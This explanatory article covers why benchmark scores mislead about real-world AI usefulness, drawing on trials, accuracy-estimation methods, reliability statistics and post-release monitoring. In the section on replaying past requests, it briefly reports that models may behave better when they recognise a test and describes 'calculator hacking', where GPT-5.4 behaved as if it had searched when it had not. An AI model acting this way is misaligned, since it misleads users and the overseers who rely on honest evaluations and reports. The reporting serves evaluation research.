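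The trial was small for an outcome this rare. Researchers would need about 22,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, even ignoring that each officer treats many patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000.

Reviewers who read the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, with about 1.7 times the odds for each. Running the model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower.

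Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) found in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* that better notes do not always mean better care. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after seeing a language model's feedback. Clinic doctors examined the same patients and judged both versions without knowing which was which. They saw little or no improvement, whereas academic doctors who read a sample of the notes without seeing the patients preferred the plans made with AI.

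The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. But they were only slightly more likely to follow recommendations that matched the doctor's own decisions than recommendations that did not. The advice led them to drop some unnecessary malaria tests and order more tests for urinary infections and anaemia, but the number of cases detected did not rise significantly.

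This casts some doubt on the reviews in Kenya, which also relied on written notes. A language model can make a treatment plan clearer and more complete on paper, but a reviewer who never met the patient cannot tell whether the plan suits them. Automated reviews may overstate the benefit even more. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the Kenyan visits, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings.

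### Breast screening in Sweden

A trial of breast screening produced much better results with an AI system designed to read X-rays. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, the AI system assigned the images to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

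The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that standard. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the interval includes 1.

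Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier results from the same trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%. The interval cancers, which screening failed to catch, are better evidence of benefit than the number of cancers found, because some of those found would never have made the woman ill.

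The four assumptions were probably easier to satisfy here. The system received ordinary screening images, and no patient had to describe anything to it. Trained radiologists used its output for the job they already did. The outcome was also closer to what a test of the system measures, because finding more cancers at screening leaves fewer to appear later. However, the women all came from one country's screening programme, and accuracy can fall sharply at a hospital with different equipment, as it did for the tissue classifiers in Camelyon17.

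### Programmers on their own projects

Raman and colleagues argue that coding differs from healthcare because developers can test a coding system in conditions much like those in which people will use it. Developers can run a program and check the result without needing a patient to act on it. Trials with programmers suggest that this argument overestimates how well coding benchmarks predict results for users.

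In 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) calls this sample unusually rigorous for the field. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools such as Cursor Pro. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. A survey of these developers would therefore have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

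METR's own time horizon estimates were more favourable to the same generation of models, at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two results are compatible, because the horizon describes a model working alone on a self-contained task, while the trial measured how much a model helps someone who already knows the project. An expert loses time writing instructions, waiting for the output and correcting it, and the horizon does not include that time.

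METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference to the time taken.

METR nevertheless thinks that the newer tools speed developers up and that its figures are too low. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI saves 50% of the time on half of them and 5% on the rest. The average saving is 27.5%, but if the developer withholds the first half, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%.

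A reanalysis of the data partly supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of developers' time over the whole sample and 12% on tasks where they had predicted, before the random draw, that it would save a lot of time. If developers can tell, even imperfectly, which tasks AI will speed up, leaving those tasks out lowers the estimate.

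METR now considers this trial design unreliable. Many developers run several AI agents at once on different tasks, so the hours spent on one task no longer measure how much work they complete in a day. Asking developers to estimate their time savings would bring back the problem that the first trial exposed. There is fairly good evidence that AI tools have improved for experienced programmers, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much time they save.

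### What collected failures can show

A trial concerns one system and one kind of work. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, take a broader approach and analyse 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law. They find three recurring problems:

- Developers use a convenient measure in place of the one that matters. One health system selected patients by their cost to the insurer instead of their medical need, and enrolled too few Black patients.
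- Evaluators mistake performance with AI for a lasting skill. Students may finish more exercises with a chatbot and learn less from them.
- An average hides failures in particular groups or places.

One case is a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in its developer's tests, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

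Mondal and Bhardwaj conclude that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic. Their cases cannot establish that, because they list only failures and don't count the deployments that went well. A list of 28 failures could come from 30 deployments or from 3,000, so the failure rate could be over 90% or under 1%.

The cases do show how a good score can coexist with a bad result, and some of the problems would survive any improvement in the benchmark. Making a test harder does not turn a patient's cost into a measure of need. Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore propose measuring utility, which they define as the change in what a person can do:

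utility = capability after using the system − capability before

The "before" term can be the person's ability before they ever used the system, or their ability without it on the same day. The choice matters for training. Suppose an office worker writes good reports with AI, but writes worse ones without it than a year ago. The worker has gained by the second measure, but may have lost by the first once the AI is taken away.

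The Kenyan data offer a little evidence on lasting effects. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which an officer's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. The officers seem to have learned what triggers an alert. They may be giving better care or just writing fuller notes, and only a test without the tool would show which. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could erode skills.

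### Trials of models already replaced

Developers can reasonably object that most of this evidence concerns old models. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in 2025 and published in 2026, after stronger models had replaced it. At the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models improve in two years by more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark in time, not a fixed estimate of what the technology can do.

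Some evidence supports the reply. METR's estimates moved from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within about a year, although the tasks and most of the developers changed along with the tools. An employer would be wrong to keep citing the earlier 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI.

Whether a newer model would change a result depends on what caused it. A better model could ask patients about symptoms they forgot to mention and stop giving opposite advice to people with the same complaint. In Raman and colleagues' breakdown, these improvements might recover most of the first 31 points. But users named a relevant condition in only 34% of cases, while the model mentioned one in 64%, so users named one about 53% as often as the model did. If a new model mentioned one in every case and that ratio stayed the same, users would name one in about 53% of cases, only slightly more than the roughly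 47% the control group managed with a search engine.

To do much better, the model would also have to help people recognise the right suggestion, which developers rarely measure. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, examined 16 benchmarks of how well models serve people's intentions, and none gave credit for helping users check an answer. They also instructed three leading models to provide such help, which raised one to the top score and made no measurable difference to another. A company that changes models may therefore have to test its product again, even if the new model is more capable.

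In Kenya, the quality of the advice was apparently not the main obstacle. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 71.6%. A newer model could correct the bad alerts and catch errors that GPT-4o missed, but it would not give officers more time to read the alerts or make them more willing to change a plan they had already explained to the patient.

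## Estimating performance before release

Randomised trials take months, and the developer has often replaced the model by the time the results come out. Developers therefore also need to forecast performance before release. They can use a labelled test set, unlabelled data collected in the new setting, or records of past use, but none of these is enough without an added assumption.

### Reweighting the test set

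Sometimes a test contains the right kinds of item in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects this by giving each item a weight:

weight = share of its type in use / share of its type in the test

A company might test a speech recogniser on 950 recordings of American speakers and 50 of British speakers, but expect 40% of its users to be British.

| Speakers | Share of test | Share of use | Weight | Accuracy in test |
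|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 95% | 60% | 0.63 | 96% |
| British | 5% | 40% | 8 | 80% |

The ordinary test accuracy is 95.2%. The weighted estimate is 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 80%, or 89.6%.

Because each British recording now counts eight times, the estimate depends heavily on only 50 recordings. Its 95% margin of error is 4.5 points, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary score. The 1,000 recordings are about as informative as 177 drawn from the actual users. Recording more British speakers would help more than refining the weights.

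The method assumes that the recogniser does as well on each group in use as it did in the test. That assumption would be wrong if the British testers read from a script in a quiet room and the British customers talk over traffic. The test must also include every group, because weighting cannot produce an estimate for Indian speakers if the test has no recordings of them.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two versions of the method. If the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not, the weights depend on the input, as they do here. If the share of each answer changes, the weights depend on the answer. For the screening tool that moved from a hospital where half the patients were ill to a clinic where 2% were, the weights are 0.04 for ill people and 1.96 for healthy ones. Applying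 them to the hospital's results, where accuracy was 90%, gives the clinic's accuracy of 85%.

### Stress tests

To build a stress test, a developer takes items with known answers and changes them in a way that should not affect the answers. For an invoice reader, the developer might scan the same 500 invoices crookedly or print the amounts in a different number format. Comparing each invoice's results with and without the change isolates its effect. Applying the change at several strengths shows whether accuracy declines gradually or drops suddenly. For agents, the change can be a fault in a tool, as in the Princeton experiment.

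The changed items need checking, because heavy blur can make an amount unreadable to anyone and a careless paraphrase can reveal part of the answer.

A stress test measures accuracy under a condition but not how often the condition occurs, so the developer has to find that out another way. Suppose the invoice reader gets 97% of straight scans right and 86% of crooked ones. If 4% of customers' scans are crooked, overall accuracy will be 96.6%, close to the ordinary score. If customers photograph their invoices with phones and half the pictures are crooked, overall accuracy will be 91.5%.

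Stress tests also leave out conditions that their designers did not anticipate and most combinations of the conditions tested. Artificial changes can be a poor substitute for real ones, since robustness to image corruptions mostly failed to carry over to natural shifts. Stress tests are therefore better for finding particular weaknesses than for predicting an overall success rate.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

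A developer can often collect plenty of data from a new setting but cannot afford to have experts label it. Garg and colleagues proposed a way to estimate accuracy from such data, called average thresholded confidence:

1. Run the model on labelled data from the familiar source, and record its accuracy and its confidence in each answer.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the accuracy.
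3. Run the model on the unlabelled data. The share of answers above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy.

Here is an example with invented scores for ten items from each source.

| Source | Confidence in each answer |
|---|---|
| Familiar, labelled | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.70, 0.58, 0.51 |
| New, unlabelled | 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.81, 0.72, 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.52, 0.45 |

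Suppose the model got eight of the ten familiar items right. A threshold of 0.65 matches that total, with eight answers above it and two below. The two below need not be the wrong answers, because only the totals have to match. Six of the new answers are above 0.65, so the predicted accuracy is 60%. A simpler method uses the model's average confidence as the prediction. It would predict 81% on the familiar data, close to the actual 80%, but 72% on the new data.

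Garg and colleagues found that thresholding was usually much more accurate than average confidence. On natural variants of ImageNet, the best version of thresholding was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. It did much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class, such as dog breeds that were missing from the training data. On four datasets of this type, its average error ranged from 7 to 18 points.

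The method assumes that the same threshold fits the new data. Garg and colleagues proved that this holds in a simplified mathematical model when only the strength of a spurious cue changes. If the genuine evidence in the inputs becomes weaker, the method can overestimate accuracy.

Another approach uses several models at once. Models' accuracies on old and new data often lie on a straight line, but a developer normally needs labels from the new data to find that line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered a way round this. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, which requires no labels. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines were nearly the same. The simplest version of their procedure is:

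1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the familiar data and on the new data.
2. Convert these rates to probits and fit a line.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line.
4. Use the line to convert a network's accuracy on the familiar data into a prediction for the new data.

For the CIFAR-10 test that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the agreement line was

probit on new data = 0.857 × probit on familiar data − 0.205

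A network with 95% accuracy on the original test has a probit of 1.645. The line predicts a probit of 1.205 on the new test, which corresponds to 88.6% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%, so the prediction is about 0.7 percentage points too high.

A developer with only one network can compare copies saved at different stages of its training. This worked slightly less well, with average errors of 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The match between the two lines held only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues had no explanation for it.

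Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods of predicting performance on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual performance, which is 1 if a method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if this correlation was above 0.7. Thresholding was effective on 19 datasets and agreement on 20.

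The table below combines their results with those of Baek and colleagues, who measured average errors on other models using a more refined version of the agreement method.

| New data | Error, thresholding | Error, agreement | Rank correlation, thresholding | Rank correlation, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 1.2 points | 1.1 points | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.1 points | 2.1 points | 0.99 | 1.00 |
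| Satellite images, later years | 1.5 points | 1.3 points | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 12.1 points | 5.0 points | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital (Camelyon17) | 11.9 points | 5.5 points | 0.30 | −0.64 |

Both methods worked well where ordinary test accuracy already predicted the ranking well, but badly on the hospital slides, where a buyer would have needed them most. On those slides, the models that the agreement method rated highest tended to perform worst. Most of the ten methods also failed on data chosen to expose spurious cues. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can label a blond man as not blond with high confidence, and a method that relies on confidence will count that answer as correct.

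The rank correlations do not measure the size of the errors, since a method that overestimated every model by 20 points would still get a perfect score. Of the 29 datasets, 27 contain images, so the results are of limited use to someone releasing a chatbot.

With the agreement method, a developer could at least have known, without any labels, not to trust the estimate for the hospital. On the tissue slides, the line accounted for only 23% of the variation in agreement, compared with over 97% where the method worked well.

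### Why no method works for every shift

Better algorithms cannot completely remove this problem. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate the accuracy of every classifier under every shift using only labelled old data and unlabelled new data, because the same unlabelled inputs can have different sets of correct labels.

Suppose a classifier labels patients ill whenever their X-ray shows a shadow. At a hospital, 500 of 1,000 patients are ill. The shadow appears in 450 of the ill patients and 150 of the healthy ones, so the classifier is right about 450 + 350 = 800 patients, or 80%. At a new clinic, 360 of 1,000 X-rays show a shadow, and nobody knows yet who is ill. The table gives two possibilities.

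| Patients at the clinic | If illness is rarer but looks the same | If a shadow means the same as before |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, ill | 90 | 270 |
| Shadow, healthy | 270 | 90 |
| No shadow, ill | 10 | 80 |
| No shadow, healthy | 630 | 560 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 83% |

In the first case, 10% of patients are ill, and 90% of ill patients have a shadow, as they did at the hospital. In the second case, 75% of patients with a shadow are ill, as was also true at the hospital. Both cases produce the same X-rays, classifier outputs and confidence scores, so thresholding and any other method that uses only this information must give the same estimate for both. Importance weighting gives 72% if the weights depend on the answer and 83% if they depend on the input, and nothing in the X-rays shows which version to use.

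Information from outside the data can settle the question. The clinic's doctors may know that roughly a tenth of their patients have the disease. If they don't, diagnosing 200 randomly chosen patients would give an estimate of accuracy with a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is enough to tell 72% from 83%. Collecting a few hundred labels from the new setting is often more worthwhile than looking for a better method that needs no labels.

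### Replaying past requests

A company with a similar product in use can test a new model on what its users have asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The developers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the developers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

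Replaying a sample of real conversations mostly avoids the need for importance weights, because the sample already contains each kind of request in the right proportion. It also makes the test harder for the model to recognise, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test, it classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of ordinary evaluations.

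OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests its forecasting method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, the method might predict 15 or about 7.

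Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Prompts chosen for their difficulty are apparently a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

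For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared replay with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. This forecast was harder to beat. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, and its overall score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most wants to know about, but nobody can tell before release which categories those will be.

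The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why such errors happened, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so that any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the test setup rather than a change in what users asked. The setup caused most of the largest errors. Without the setup's effect, they estimate, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They think the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since corrected this.

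OpenAI tested its own method on its own models. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but they had changed the procedure after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The sample excluded business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

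Even with a perfect setup, replay assumes that people will ask the new model for the same things as the old one. People may ask for different things if the new model can do more, and old conversations contain no requests for abilities that did not exist. The researchers also regenerate only one reply per conversation, so they do not see how users would respond to it.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses for 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. A detector that had to pick the real session from a pair at first chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, about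 what guessing would give.

Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. With WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to settle a choice between two products.

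### Components that pass alone

Differences between the test setup and the product can also mislead engineers who test one part of a system at a time. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor. Language models can now write kernels, and researchers usually test each one alone for correctness and speed.

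In one case, a language model rewrote a kernel in an image classifier. The new kernel was much faster when tested alone but made the complete classifier slower. In the isolated test, the kernel had to fetch its data from the processor's main memory, and the new version was good at that. In the classifier, the preceding step had just produced the data, which were still in fast temporary storage, so the original kernel was already quick.

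Another kernel had a bug that made it read slightly past the end of its data. In the isolated test, the neighbouring memory happened to be readable, so the kernel passed. In the full model, the same read could reach forbidden memory and crash the program. Repeating the isolated test would not have revealed the bug, because the conditions for the crash never arose there.

Zeng and colleagues present these as illustrations, so they don't show how often kernels fail this way. The researchers recommend using the isolated test for quick screening and accepting a kernel only after it has worked inside the complete model on a realistic workload. The same precaution makes sense for a company that buys a well-tested model and adds its own instructions, search tools and databases.

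### How many trials high reliability needs

An estimate that is off by two percentage points can be good enough for choosing between systems with 80% and 90% accuracy, but not for determining whether a system fails once in 50 attempts or once in 1,000. To tell those failure rates apart, developers need a great many direct trials under realistic conditions.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. It then completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a system with failure rate p would produce it only 5% of the time:

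(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The accounts department was applying this formula when it needed nearly 600 error-free invoices to show an error rate below 0.5%. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, or roughly 4,700 trials for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Even good systems often fail once during testing. A system that fails on average once in 2,000 trials, half the allowed rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

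Sample size also limits what replay can find. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, self-driving cars would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a single death to show that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 11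 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer.

Less serious outcomes are more common, so measuring their rates takes far fewer miles. At Kalra and Paddock's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet could drive 3.9 million injury-free miles, in about two months, to show that it is no worse than human drivers. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still handle a rare, deadly situation badly. Direct evidence about deaths has to come mainly from cars already in service.

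The calculation assumes the system stays the same throughout. If the company in the example updated its software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles, less than 1% of the 275 million. The company could combine the miles from several versions only by assuming no update made the cars more dangerous. Updates can introduce new failures, as when calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. A developer can reduce the risk by running the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and examining every difference, but the comparison cannot reveal a failure in a situation nobody has recorded.

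The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Running the Princeton group's 26 airline tasks 116 times each would produce more than 3,000 trials, but no evidence about a request unlike any of the 26. Likewise, if only 1% of the 275 million miles were in snow, driving those 2.75 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate in snow was less than about 100 times the human average. A company that wanted to expand from Arizona to Minnesota would therefore have to collect most of its evidence again.

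## Measuring performance after release

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test, and some requests are unlike anything users have asked before. Both occur once a product is in use, so its developer can learn things from live use that no earlier test could have shown. But performance is harder to measure in live use because requests don't come with correct answers to check the product's responses against.

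### Trying out a new version

Shadow running sends live inputs to both a new system and the one in service. The new system's outputs are logged but nobody acts on them, so the developer learns what it would have produced on current inputs at no risk to users. Four US health systems did something similar when they replaced a sepsis alert made by Epic, which sells hospital record software. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that the new version raised the alerts while the old one kept scoring the same patients silently. They would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

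Because nobody acts on a shadow system's outputs, developers can't learn from its log how people would respond to them or what harm would follow. In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 5%, then 25%, and stops if something goes badly wrong. The purpose is to find serious failures while few people are exposed to them. If a service gets 100,000 requests a day, the new version receives 1,000 of them at the 1% stage, so the developer needs a month without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Two days without a failure would rule out only rates above about 1 in 670.

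A staged release is a poor way to find out whether the new version is better, because a rise in complaints may be due to the new version or to something else that week, such as a public holiday. A randomised live comparison, often called an A/B test, removes this doubt by assigning users to the old or new version by chance over the same period. Small effects take many users to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complaints from 4% to 3.5%, a company needs about 23,000 users in each group. The company also has to choose an outcome it can observe quickly, such as a rating, but users may rate a confident wrong answer highly.

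### Correcting an automated judge

A lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and the Swedish screening trial allowed up to two years for missed cancers to appear. A chatbot's developer usually never learns whether an answer was right, so developers often have a language model judge the outputs. The model can grade every output at low cost, but if its scores tend to be too high, grading more outputs does not correct them.

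In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-checked sample to correct a large machine-judged one:

corrected rate = judge's pass rate on all outputs − (judge's pass rate on the sample − people's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 92% of 100,000 outputs. In a random sample of 500 of them, the judge also passes 92%, but people pass 88%. The judge's rate is 4 points too high, so the corrected rate for all the outputs is 88%.

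The judge can help correct for a sample that is harder than usual. In this example, people also passed 88% of the sample, the same as the corrected rate. If the sample had happened to contain more hard requests, the judge might have passed 90% of it and people 86%. The people's figure alone would then be 2 points too low, but the corrected rate would still be 88%, which is 92% minus the 4-point gap between the judge and people.

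The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( variance of the judge's verdicts / 100,000 + variance of the judge's errors / 500 )

An error counts as +1 when the judge passes a bad output and −1 when it fails a good one, and agreement counts as 0. If the judge wrongly passed 30 of the 500 hand-checked outputs and wrongly failed 10, the variance of its errors is 40/500 − 0.04², or 0.078. The margin is then 2.5 points, giving an interval of 85.5% to 90.5%. The 100,000 judged outputs account for less than 1% of the total variance. Judging a million outputs would leave the margin at 2.5 points, while checking 1,000 by hand instead of 500 would cut it to 1.7.

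The benefit also depends on how often the judge disagrees with people, even if its average error stays at 4 points.

| Judge's errors among the 500 | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 wrongly passed, none wrongly failed | 1.7 points |
| 30 wrongly passed, 10 wrongly failed | 2.5 points |
| 50 wrongly passed, 30 wrongly failed | 3.5 points |
| No judge, only the 500 human checks | 2.8 points |

The company would do better to ignore the worst of these judges. Later versions of the method avoid this problem by giving poor judges less weight.

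All of this requires a random sample. If people check only the outputs that users complained about, the correction will be wrong for the other outputs. The correction also becomes outdated, because a new version of the product may make mistakes that the judge is better or worse at noticing.

### Drift and false alarms

Drift is a distribution shift that develops over time after release. Companies often look for it by comparing this week's inputs with those from a reference period, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But inputs can change without a loss of accuracy, and the reverse can also happen. If a supplier redesigns its invoices, the comparison would raise an alarm even though an invoice reader may handle the new layout perfectly. The comparison would miss a concept shift, such as a change in tax law, where accuracy falls although the invoices look the same.

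A busy service will also detect drift too small to matter. With 100,000 invoices a week, a rise in one supplier's share from 10% to 10.4% is statistically significant.

Testing repeatedly for a change in performance makes false alarms more likely. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If a company tests each day's data separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Engineers who get such alarms every few weeks will learn to ignore them.

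Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, build on a test designed for continuous checking. After each batch of data, the developer raises an alarm if

lower bound on the average error rate since release > upper bound on the error rate before release + tolerance

The lower bound is loose enough to hold at every check at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the developer sets in advance, however often anyone checks.

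Averaging errors over the whole period since release delays the response to a change. Suppose a model runs for 300 days with a 5% error rate, which then jumps to 15%. If the developer tolerates a rise of 2 points, the average takes 75 days after the jump to reach the 7% threshold, even if the developer knows the error rates exactly. Restarting the average every month would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

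This test needs correct answers, but Schirmer and colleagues extend it to unlabelled data by using the model's uncertainty in place of its errors. Their guarantee then depends on an assumption about how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, and whether it still does as the data change. A shift that makes the model confidently wrong may go unnoticed, as it may with the methods for estimating accuracy without labels before release.

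### Systems that alter their own evidence

Once people act on a system's outputs, the system affects the data that its developer uses to judge it. Suppose a lender's system approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. Judged by those loans alone, its decisions look 95% correct. If 180 of the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, it was right about only 785 of the 1,000, or 78.5%. The lender can't discover this from its records, because it never made those loans. It could find out by approving a small random share of the applicants its system would reject, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

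If a doctor responds to a sepsis alert by treating the patient early, and the treatment prevents sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records.

An alert can also raise its own measured accuracy by changing what doctors do. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition of sepsis that counts an infection as suspected when doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. The researchers warn that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four health systems, which makes a large effect less likely. But the hospitals were using the older version's alerts before the change, so the historical rates may contain some of the same bias.

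### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

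In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the Epic sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the usual alert threshold, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cite these figures as a reason to test the model in more hospitals. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients, or about 180 of every 1,000. About 22 of those 180 would have sepsis, and the model would miss another 44 patients who had it.

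The meta-analysis found a pooled result of 0.65 across three studies, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some hospitals could therefore achieve results within Epic's range, and Michigan's result did not apply to all of them. A hospital could find out how well the model worked there only by testing it on its own patients.

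Wong and colleagues name several probable causes. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but doctors who order antibiotics already suspect an infection, so a high score may come too late to be useful. Epic had also tested the model against labels that did not follow clinical criteria.

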